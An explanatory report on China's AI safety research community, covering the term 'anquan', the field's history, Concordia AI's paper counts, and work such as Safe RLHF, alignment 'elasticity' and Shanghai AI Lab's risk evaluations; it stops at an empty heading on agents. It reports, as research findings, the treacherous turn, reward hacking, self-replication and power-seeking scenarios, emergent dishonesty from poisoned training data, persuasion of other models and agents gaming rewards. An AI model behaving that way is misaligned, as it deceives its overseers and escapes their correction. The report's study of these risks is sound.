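# The AI safety research community in China: who does the work, how to follow it and how to join or collaborate

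## What AI safety means in China and how the research community formed

China's AI safety research community studies how advanced AI systems could do severe harm and how to prevent it. Most of the research groups are at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. Other researchers work in state-backed laboratories, in companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and in a few independent organisations. Before 2023, the community amounted to a handful of scientists who had written about the dangers of very capable AI. Foreign observers still disagree about how serious the Chinese effort is, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security".

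### Anquan: one word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) defines AI safety in English as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI, such as accidents and misuse, and AI security as protection of the AI systems themselves from attack. The Chinese term "AI *anquan*" (人工智能安全) covers both, and it can also include political risks. An early think-tank white paper, which Stanford's DigiChina project translated as *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)*, covers risks ranging from structural unemployment to threats against the "political system".

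A Chinese text about AI anquan may therefore deal with a chatbot's answers about Taiwan, the theft of training data, a model that copies itself to another server, or several of these at once. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, went through a 2025 report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. The report covers models that make up facts, black-market hacking tools, low-quality machine-written posts on a news platform, and "value alignment lapses". Ding translates anquan as "Safety/Security" and leaves the reader to work out which is meant.

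In February 2024 TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued a document on how companies should check the training data and output of generative AI services. The drafters' own English title was "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used "safety" instead, in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, and explained in a note that the drafters mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. When TC260 later turned the document into a national standard, ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* used "content security". Someone who saw only the titles might think they referred to three different documents, one about hacking, one about accidents and one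 about censorship.

The third label fits best. The document lists more than 30 risks, including algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, and also mentions deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons. But as Concordia AI points out, it prescribes no concrete measures for these last three. Its precise tests concern content. For example, a company must check at least 4,000 samples of its training data and find 96% of them compliant. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) describes this family of standards as a response to the leadership's worry about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. In Chinese documents of this kind, the list of risks and the required tests are a much better guide to what is covered than the English title.

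The same ambiguity contributes to a dispute about a pledge that 17 Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. It closely follows commitments that developers from around the world made at the Seoul AI summit, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took it as evidence of a surprising consensus between Chinese and American developers on safeguards. Alex Colville, in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), thinks this convergence is imagined. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the TC260 standards, where violations of "core socialist values" come first in a list of 31 main risks and developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and described the government's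 efforts to preserve ethnic cultures.

Colville has good evidence that these companies control content for political reasons under the name of anquan, but that doesn't show they meant only this when they signed a text modelled on the Seoul commitments. A company can filter answers about Xinjiang and also test whether its model would help someone make a nerve agent. Outsiders can tell whether it does both only by looking at what it tests and publishes.

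### The other terms, and who does the work

*Frontier AI safety* is narrower, covering severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models, including dangerous misuse, deception and loss of control. Concordia AI also includes specialised systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering, but excludes autonomous weapons.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers in China, as elsewhere, usually use some variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer.

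*Loss of control* is when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. According to a Chinese AI safety framework written in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, it cannot be ruled out that a future AI will obtain outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) identifies this as the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in such a framework.

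An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) contrasts one such model, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the closed models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Openness helps safety because outside researchers can inspect the model and use it for defensive work, but it also creates risks because anyone can alter the model and pass it on, and the developer can't recall the copies.

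Five kinds of actor do or support AI safety work in China. Most of the research groups that Concordia AI has identified are at universities, including Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. State-backed institutes include Shanghai AI Lab, which builds models and runs a large safety programme, and the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls CnAISDA China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the government-backed testing bodies of the UK and other countries. Companies train most of the leading models and decide which safeguards to build in. There are few independent organisations. One is Concordia AI, which has offices in Beijing and Singapore, advises on policy, convenes meetings and runs its own tests. Foreign partners are mostly scientists, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.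 Bengio and Russell convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

### Early writing, 2015 to 2022

Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, published an essay in January 2015 on whether people could build a "superbrain". He saw no fundamental barrier and expected it to be clear by 2025 whether machines could surpass humans. He was hopeful and thought such a mind might be less narrow than ours, but he conceded that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen" (as translated in Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*). Huang later headed the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote a long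 essay on the risks of superintelligence. Ding devoted *ChinAI Newsletter 14* to it and admitted that he had not heard of Zhao before.

These were exceptions. Concordia's researchers found that a few leading experts had voiced worries by 2016, and that more academics did so after OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2020 (summarized in the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, 2023). Even then, neither of the country's two top AI conferences, the World AI Conference in Shanghai and BAAI's conference in Beijing, held a dedicated discussion of the subject.

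The best-known text from this period is *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). People usually attribute it to its two senior authors, Huang and Gao Wen, but it has seven authors, who wrote it with funding from a consulting project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that can handle many kinds of intelligent task, whereas today's narrow systems need a separate program for each. They trace the danger to uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an uncontrollable "autonomous consciousness".

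Much of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* stands in the reference list of *Technical Countermeasures* beside Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and the American paper "Concrete problems in AI safety". From Bostrom the authors take the "treacherous turn", the possibility that an AI obeys people while it is weak and stops once it is stronger than they are. They draw a consequence for testing. If a system can choose its behaviour to suit its situation, then watching it behave well early in development gives no sound basis for trusting it later. So they turn to the system's motives, and go through Bostrom's four ways of shaping them:

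- Direct specification: write down rules or goals for the system. The difficulty is precision, since a machine with the goal of making people smile could make them happy or could stimulate their facial muscles.
- Domesticity: give the system modest ambitions, so that it limits its own behaviour.
- Augmentation: start from an agent whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent. Nobody can promise that the motives survive the upgrade.
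- Indirect normativity: specify a process by which the system works out the right standard for itself.

The paper also acknowledges that Chinese academics and companies paid more attention to developing AI than to its anquan, and that China was behind the leading international research in this area.

The article is weak as research. Logogram calls it meandering and shows where it contradicts itself: it proposes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give an AI human values, then says a paragraph later that reproducing the evolution of those values would be extremely difficult and would require simulating the whole brain. It also uses "consciousness" both for something AI should acquire and for what makes AI dangerous. The article matters more for who wrote it. Gao and Huang both belonged to a committee that advises the government on AI strategy, and they wrote in a journal of the national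 engineering academy that an intelligence explosion would end in catastrophe by default.

Little research on alignment followed at first. Concordia, then a small consultancy, ran what it described as the first lecture series on the subject in China. The series had foreign speakers such as Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, and Concordia translated readings to go with it. Most Chinese researchers interested in safety kept working on older technical topics, such as making models robust against manipulated inputs.

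### 2023

Chinese discussion of frontier safety took off in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, according to Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in the Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China*. That spring Huang signed the open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, which called for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed it too, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In May Zeng also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which treats human extinction from AI as a risk to be taken seriously worldwide. Two Tsinghua researchers, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan, signed as well, making three Chinese signatories out of more than 370, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023).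 Zeng repeated the extinction warning when he briefed the UN Security Council, and BAAI's 2023 conference discussed frontier risks at length, after leaving them out in the past.

Concordia published its first overview of the field on 23 October 2023. The report was about 160 pages long and, to Concordia's knowledge, the first attempt at a comprehensive map. Concordia found at least thirteen notable laboratories with recent safety papers, and some internationally notable work on robustness. It also found that Chinese evaluations of language models did not look for dangerous capabilities and that companies had mostly taken a passive approach to frontier risks. Brian Tse, Concordia's chief executive, took the report to the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park the following week.

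China's government also attended that summit. Wu Zhaohui, then vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening plenary about keeping AI under human control and giving developing countries a larger voice. China then signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which governments called for continued research on frontier AI safety and an inclusive global dialogue. Several Chinese academics at the summit, including Andrew Yao, went much further than their government by signing a statement that advanced AI will pose an existential risk in the coming decades. According to a press report in *Chinese scientists acknowledge xrisk* (2023), their demands included shutdown procedures, compulsory registration of advanced systems and a requirement that developers spend 30% of their research budgets on safety.

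The signature was a diplomatic commitment and did not change domestic priorities. Six months later, Concordia AI found that China's top leaders were promoting both faster development and stronger anquan, with no apparent focus on frontier risks. Scientific work on safety continued. By the end of the year of the signing, teams led by Shanghai AI Lab had released papers on aligning language models, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5* reported, and a forum organised by Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology on 9 December had included a session dedicated to frontier safety.

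Logogram makes a fair case that these statements were not aimed mainly at foreigners, since many come from Chinese-language speeches to Chinese listeners that nobody promoted abroad. Still, it seems plausible that some experts took up the subject to look farsighted. Huang is harder to judge, because he has warned about advanced AI for a decade but BAAI has not become a major producer of safety research. Shanghai AI Lab has become one, though its director, Zhou Bowen, came to the topic later than Huang.

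### The situation in late 2026

Chinese regulation now addresses loss of control, once a subject for essays. In May 2026 three government bodies named it as a risk of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. A mandatory national standard for agents is being drafted. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen chairs a new TC260 working group on AI safety, which first met on 31 March. In July Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference to encourage open source, and The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) notes that he also warned about AI in the same speech. Open weights are now a safety question as well as a commercial one, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* predicts that the government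 may sort such models into tiers by risk. Autumn headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* include a third edition of the national safety framework, a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance. These steps do not amount to support for slowing AI development. When American AI executives called for a slower pace of frontier development in September, the state newspaper China Daily dismissed it as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. Tse told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them.

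## How much safety research China produces and how it is counted

Researchers in China released 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from an average of about seven a month in 2023. Both figures come from Concordia AI's database, as do the figures that journalists and newsletter writers quote. Other observers describe the trend less precisely. The Carnegie Endowment, for example, wrote in 2024 of a "growing number of research papers". Estimates of how much safety research China produces therefore depend mostly on how Concordia AI counts it.

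The May 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* gave separate average paper counts for the previous six months and the seven months before that. At the end of 2024, Concordia AI extended the database to mid-December and calculated yearly averages. Tse (2025), in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, told American readers that the volume of papers had "more than doubled over the past year". Concordia AI released the 2026 edition on 14 July with an interactive companion website, and EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the report's main figures.

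| Period | Papers a month | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly April to October 2023 | 6 | seven-month average | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
| Roughly November 2023 to April 2024 | nearly 15 | six-month average | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
| 2023, from April | about 7 | yearly average | Concordia AI |
| 2024, to mid-December | 18 | yearly average | Concordia AI |
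| June 2025 | about 36 | single month | EconoTimes |
| April 2026 | 57 | single month | EconoTimes |

### How a paper gets into the database

The May 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* sets out the method. A paper has to meet four conditions:

1. It came out in April 2023 or later. A preprint, which nobody has yet reviewed, counts as much as a conference paper.
2. Chinese authors made a substantial contribution to it.
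3. It studies frontier models, which here means mostly large models or AI models for scientific research.
4. It deals with safety as Concordia AI defines it in English, which is narrower than *anquan*.

Concordia AI then assigns the paper to one of four research directions, adapted from those of Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in the US. *Alignment* covers work on controlling what a system is inclined to do. *Robustness* covers resistance to outside interference, such as prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. *Systemic safety* covers wider risks, including cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes. *Monitoring* covers tests for dangerous capabilities, attempts to explain what happens inside a model (interpretability), and other topics, such as hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted in a model.

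Concordia AI counts a paper by Fudan University's language-processing group on watermarks, hidden signals that show that a machine wrote a text. The paper is included, under systemic safety, because it concerns large language models and its authors work in Shanghai. Concordia AI excludes papers on protecting a model's parameters from theft, which it treats as security, but includes papers on making a model resist malicious prompts, although many people would call that security too.

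The third condition excludes the most research. Concordia AI chose it to get a clearly defined set of papers and acknowledges that it leaves out many safety-relevant papers on smaller models. Interpretability is especially affected because much of that research uses small models. The 2024 edition reported that Chinese interpretability research was relatively lacking, but that finding was partly a result of this condition.

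Some papers fall between safety research and ordinary product development. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville describes a June paper from Alibaba's Qwen team about how to reward coding agents reliably. The team concludes that reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score without doing the task as intended, is an inevitable result of sustained training towards an imperfect goal. Qwen needs to know this to build better coding agents, but it is also a finding about alignment. Careful people could disagree about whether to count the paper as safety research, and there will be more papers like it as companies train more agents.

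Deciding which groups count as Chinese also takes some judgement. The 2024 list of leading groups includes Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company. It also includes a ByteDance team whose relevant research came from staff in the US, so Concordia AI left that team off its map of the groups.

### What makes a group "key"

For every paper in the database, Concordia AI notes the last two or three authors, whom it calls "anchor" authors. In computer science, the senior people who guided a project usually come last. A research group is "key" if at least one member has been an anchor author on at least three of the papers.

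In the 2024 edition those three papers had to fall within about a year, so a laboratory could qualify with one professor who supervised a safety paper every four months. But a laboratory where three professors each supervised two papers would not qualify, despite having six papers in the database, unless the professors were also listed near the end of the author lists on each other's papers.

*The State of AI Safety in China* listed 13 groups in October 2023 and 11 in May 2024, even though the number of papers was rising fast. The list shrank because Concordia AI raised the minimum for inclusion to three papers. It dropped five groups that no longer had enough relevant work, merged two at Tsinghua because Professor Huang Minlie led the research at both, and added four.

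By December 2024 there were 24 key groups. Company laboratories had increased from two to five, and universities accounted for most of the rest of the growth. Concordia AI suggested that more researchers might be making frontier safety their main focus, since the number of groups had doubled while monthly output held steady. But the increase could also come from how groups were counted. Based on the monthly averages, the database roughly doubled too, from about 130 papers in May to about 270 in December. If Concordia AI looked for three papers anywhere in the database, and no longer within a single year, a professor who supervised two safety papers a year would miss the May list and make the December one without doing anything differently.

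The July 2026 report lists 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. That is only four more than in December 2024, though monthly output had roughly tripled. If a group still needed only three papers since 2023 to qualify, none could drop off the list, and it's hard to believe that only four new ones would have been added. Concordia AI has probably changed the rule again, perhaps by raising the threshold or counting only recent papers. EconoTimes reports the number but not the rule, so the rise from 24 to 28 isn't reliable evidence of slow growth.

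No single institution dominates Chinese AI safety research. EconoTimes and ChinaTalk both put Shanghai AI Lab's share of papers at roughly one in ten. If that held in April 2026, the lab's researchers co-authored five or six papers that month, presumably often with university colleagues. Because a paper by three institutions can be counted once for each, the lab's share of the actual work is probably below a tenth.

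### How fast the output is growing

The number of papers rose from 36 in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026, a factor of 1.58 in ten months. If growth was steady, output was growing by a factor of about 1.7 a year, which would double it every 15 months.

This estimate depends on two single months, and monthly counts are noisy. If papers appear independently at some underlying rate, the count for one month typically differs from that rate by about its square root, which is 6 papers for a rate of 36 and 7 or 8 for a rate of 57. The resulting 95% range for yearly growth is a factor of about 1.05 to 2.9, so the two figures alone are compatible with anything from almost no growth to a near tripling. The true uncertainty is probably wider, because machine learning researchers rush to finish papers for the same few conference deadlines. "Around 36" is also an odd way to report a count of papers, and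 someone may have read it off a chart.

Averages over several months smooth out noise but can hide when a change happened, as with the "nearly 15" papers a month for the winter of 2023–24. Six papers a month from April to October 2023 makes 42. The later average of seven a month for 2023 implies about 63 from April to December, which leaves roughly ten each for November and December. For the six months from November to April to average 15, the first four months of 2024 must have averaged about 17. Concordia AI rounds its averages, so this is rough, but it suggests that output jumped around the turn of the year and was already close to its 2024 average of 18 a month. Comparing "15 in May 2024" with "18 in December 2024" would suggest slow growth during 2024, when there was probably almost none.

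Concordia AI noticed the flat line at the time and wrote that interest might have levelled off after the sharp rise that followed ChatGPT. It expected the 2024 momentum to continue in 2025 and possibly accelerate if AI agents and other new fields drew researchers in. By June 2025 the monthly figure was twice the 2024 average, which fits Tse's claim of a doubling. The count of 57 papers the following April makes it unlikely that the June figure was a fluke.

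A longer baseline gives a steadier estimate. Output rose from 18 papers a month in 2024 to 57 in April 2026, a factor of 3.2 in about 21 months, or 1.9 a year. The endpoint is still a single month, but an error of 7 or 8 papers matters much less when the total change is this large. If Concordia AI kept its criteria for including papers the same, output has roughly tripled since 2024 and nearly doubled each year. The 2026 report and its companion website are the places to check whether it did. Comparing twelve-month totals under one fixed set of rules would give a cleaner measure.

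### What a count of papers leaves out

The most obvious thing these counts leave out is quality. In 2024, Concordia AI tried to assess it by looking at the anchor authors' careers. In 8 of the 11 key groups, at least one anchor author had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or was on a Stanford list of the most-cited 2% of scientists in their field. *The State of AI Safety in China* concludes that these groups are likely to produce high-quality safety research. That inference is weak, because a professor can earn such honours for work on computer vision and then be listed last on a student's mediocre safety paper, and a whole group qualifies if it has one such professor. Concordia AI itself calls the measures incomplete and lagging, and encourages readers to look at the papers.

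A safety paper also does not show that its authors worry about severe risks. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that some experts publish on safety partly to look farsighted. If so, the database counts their papers the same as those from a group that has studied AI deception for years.

It is also unclear how much of this research reaches the models that people use. Most key groups are at universities, while companies train most of the leading models, and no entry in the database records whether a developer adopted a method. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.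 A country can produce dozens of safety papers a month while its companies publish very little about the safety of their own products. The companies may have tested more than they published, since Colville notes that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal tests. A count of papers could therefore understate companies' safety work or overstate their caution.

Paper counts are also a poor guide to jobs. Nick Corvino, who lived in Beijing and wrote about the field for ChinaTalk in October 2026, met many talented people who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but found only "a handful of positions" outside underfunded doctoral programmes. The field can still produce 57 papers a month because doctoral students have to publish, and a student can write two safety papers and then take a job in advertising technology. For someone who wants to join the field, the number of key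 groups is a rough guide to how many supervisors to consider, but it gives very little information about job prospects after graduation.

The published figures don't include the total number of Chinese papers on large models, so readers can't tell whether Chinese researchers are shifting towards safety or whether safety is growing along with everything else. If that total also grew by a factor of 1.7 a year, safety's share would not have changed. The figures don't cover other countries either. To say whether 57 papers is a lot by American or British standards, someone would have to apply the same four conditions to American or British authors and decide how to count papers that Chinese and foreign researchers write together.

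Concordia AI is also part of the field it measures. It convenes Chinese safety researchers and wants foreign governments to take them seriously, and Tse cited the growth in papers to make that case in his article for Time. There is no sign that this has distorted the numbers. Concordia AI has published unwelcome results, including the flat output of 2024 and the shortage of interpretability work, and it makes the database available, so sceptics can check each entry. Bias is more likely in the borderline papers, which a sympathetic reader will tend to count as safety research.

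## What the main research groups work on

Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University studies how to train a language model to refuse harmful requests without making it useless, and why that training is so easy to undo. Shanghai AI Lab also trains models for safety, but much of its safety work is risk evaluation. The groups at Tsinghua and Fudan and Zeng Yi's group in Beijing build tests for models. In 2026, many Chinese researchers turned to testing AI agents.

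### Safe RLHF at Peking University

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gives each answer a single score that combines helpfulness and harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is complete and well organised, while the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. An annotator choosing the better answer must weigh helpfulness against harmlessness in a single judgement, and two annotators may weigh them differently.

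The group therefore had 70 annotators mark each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 kinds of harm, then rank answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The annotators agreed with each other on 69% of the helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of the safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall ranking.

Two models learn from these labels. The reward model, R, predicts how helpful people will find an answer. The cost model, C, predicts how harmful they will find it, with positive numbers for harmful answers and negative numbers for harmless ones. The training problem is then:

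$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] \le -d$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the language model's answer, θ is the model's parameters, and 𝔼 is the average over prompts and answers. A larger d makes the limit stricter. Dai and colleagues used d = 0 in the first of three training rounds and d = 3 in the other two, where the average cost therefore had to be −3 or lower.

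They enforced the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works like a price on harm. Training pushes the language model towards answers with a high value of R − λC, and after each step it also adjusts the price:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar{C} + d)$$

C̄ is the recent average cost and α is a step size. When the average cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive and λ rises. When it is below the limit, the model is safer than it needs to be, so λ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

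For example, suppose the average cost stays at −1 under the group's third-round settings (λ starts at 1, α = 0.04 and d = 3), and a risky question has two possible answers. The detailed answer has a reward of 8 and a cost of 2, and the cautious one has a reward of 3 and a cost of −2. At λ = 1 the detailed answer scores 6 and the cautious one 5, so training favours the detailed answer. But the average cost is 2 above the limit, so the logarithm of λ rises by 0.08 and λ becomes 1.08. Two more steps raise it to 1.18 and then 1.30. The cautious answer now scores 5.6 and the detailed one 5.4, so training favours the cautious answer.

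The group tested the simpler option of a fixed λ, trying seven weights from 0.01 to 100 with GPT-4 as the judge. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the moving λ.

The experiments started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model built on Meta's LLaMA. Annotators judged 53.08% of its answers to the test prompts harmful. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, that fell to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original, so the drop didn't come simply from refusing everything.

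This is a large improvement, but the test was fairly favorable to the model. The group compiled the test prompts itself, and some came from the same red-teaming sessions (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers) that supplied training prompts. The test covered only single questions, not longer conversations. The third-round cost model also misclassified about one in seven answers when judging whether they were safe. The 2.45% figure combines political answers with help for criminals, because one of the 14 harm categories is "Controversial Topics, Politics".

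A more basic weakness is that the limit applies to the average cost. Nine answers with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +6 average −3, which satisfies the limit even though one answer in ten is clearly harmful. Dai and colleagues first required that no answer have a positive cost, but relaxed this because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee it.

Several later methods change this part of the design. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, not only its average. SafeDPO keeps the constraint but replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original method to models that also take images.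 Researchers were still building on Safe RLHF three years after it came out, which is a better sign of its value than the 2.45%. The group's release of its data and code probably helped.

### Why safety training comes undone

Safe RLHF assumes that a model trained to be safe will stay safe. Other researchers had already found that a small amount of further training can undo a model's safety, sometimes even when the new data is harmless. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), again with Yang as senior author, tried to explain why in *Language Models Resist Alignment*.

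Their explanation is that a language model behaves somewhat like a spring. Pre-training on an enormous amount of text gives it most of its behaviour, and safety training, which uses far less data, then stretches it slightly. They call its tendency to return to its pre-trained behaviour *elasticity*.

The mathematical argument treats the model as a compression program, since a model that predicts text well can also encode that text in fewer bits. Suppose the model learns from a large pre-training set D₁, a smaller alignment set D₂ and a very small new set D₃. As D₃ grows, the model's fit to both older sets gets worse, and the theorem compares how fast:

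$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, l is the size of D₃ relative to D₂, and Θ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. If the pre-training set is 1,000 times as large as the alignment set, the effect of alignment wears off roughly 1,000 times as fast as the effect of pre-training.

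Real training only partly fits the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes the model learns from all three datasets together, whereas developers use them one after another. It also assumes the data follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few patterns account for much of the total. Ji and colleagues call this choice of distribution the theory's main limitation.

In the first of two kinds of experiment, they fine-tuned Llama models with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters in three stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later copies, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which they take as evidence that models resist alignment. The gap varied a lot, with losses of 0.227 and 0.323 in one comparison and 0.2320 and 0.2327 in another. Part of it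 could arise because the two directions use different texts, and earlier copies may write answers that are easier to predict.

The other experiment is more convincing. The group trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up worse than models with less. The same happened when the task was to write positive film reviews and the later examples were negative. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training data. However, the largest model in the size comparison had 7 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's, so the pattern may not hold for models that large.

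If the pattern does hold at that scale, it is a particular problem for open-weight models, because someone with a few hundred harmful examples can undo much of the alignment of even a carefully aligned model. Ji and colleagues warn that better techniques for reversing alignment would make this very cheap. They suggest filtering harmful material out of the pre-training data, which is effective but expensive.

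Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, lists several papers from early 2026 on restoring the safety that models lose in further training (*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, 2026). Researchers at Zhejiang University and elsewhere propose repairing a fine-tuned model's safety with a single example. Another team, led from Peking University, writes about finding and reactivating "hidden safety mechanisms" in models after further training. If these mechanisms do survive, some of the alignment that seems to have worn off is still in the model, and developers might recover it with little effort.

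### Shanghai AI Lab: training models and measuring risks

Shanghai AI Lab organises its safety research around what it calls the AI-45° Law. *R²AI* (2025) explains the idea with a graph of safety against capability, on which an AI system should develop along the diagonal. Short dips below the line are tolerable, but staying below it raises the risk of catastrophe. Going above it may needlessly hold back innovation.

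The 45° law is a policy goal, not a scientific law. The 45° angle is meaningful only if a unit of safety equals a unit of capability, and there is no agreed way to compare the two. Under this goal, too much safety is also a mistake, which fits the Chinese leadership's habit of promoting development and *anquan* together. Someone who thinks safety research is already far behind would not accept the diagonal as the right target.

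*SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes the lab's attempt to build a model that meets this goal. The model works with text and images and reasons step by step before it answers. The lab trained it with SafeLadder, a staged form of reinforcement learning in which several automatic verifiers judge the model's output by different principles. The paper reports that safety and general reasoning improved together, and concludes that the two can "coevolve".

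Safe RLHF treats helpfulness and harmlessness as competing goals, but Dai and colleagues also improved both at once, because they started from a weak model with room for improvement in each. SafeWork-R1 may have improved both safety and capability for the same reason. To show that the goals no longer conflict, the lab would have to start from a model already near the best achievable combination of the two and still improve both.

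Shanghai AI Lab's risk evaluations deal more directly with severe harm. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones, and no model reached red. Most models were green on self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models were yellow. According to AI Frontiers, these evaluations build on global best practice.

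Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), including the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, published version 1.5 under the same title in February. They tested 13 models available by the end of January 2026, eight from Chinese companies and five from American ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They updated five of the seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion between agents.

Liu and colleagues studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a small amount of bad data makes a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. They found that contaminating 1–5% of the training data was enough to cause it, and that lowering the share of bad examples made the models only slightly more honest. This fits the Peking group's finding that a small fine-tuning set can have a disproportionate effect. It matters for any company that trains on its users' text, where a few per cent of bad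 data would be easy to miss.

To test persuasion, the researchers had models try to change other models' opinions. Recent reasoning models were much better at this than earlier generations, and a new training method reduced the shift in opinion by up to 62.36%. Because the experiment measured the opinions of models, it is weaker evidence of how easily these systems could manipulate people.

Liu and colleagues also examined what they call "mis-evolution", when an agent's behavior gets worse as it adds to its own memory and tools. Some agents learned to game their rewards or reused unsafe tools, and safety reminders in the prompt helped only superficially. But agents that took part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe.

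In the cyber tests, models solved easy and medium hacking puzzles but failed at long tasks, and they rarely found the error when a first attempt went wrong. These results will go out of date faster than the others, and they don't show what models released after January 2026 can do. Unfortunately, none of the 13 models is the lab's own, and the lab would have known more about how those were trained.

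### Agents: Tsinghua, Fudan and many others

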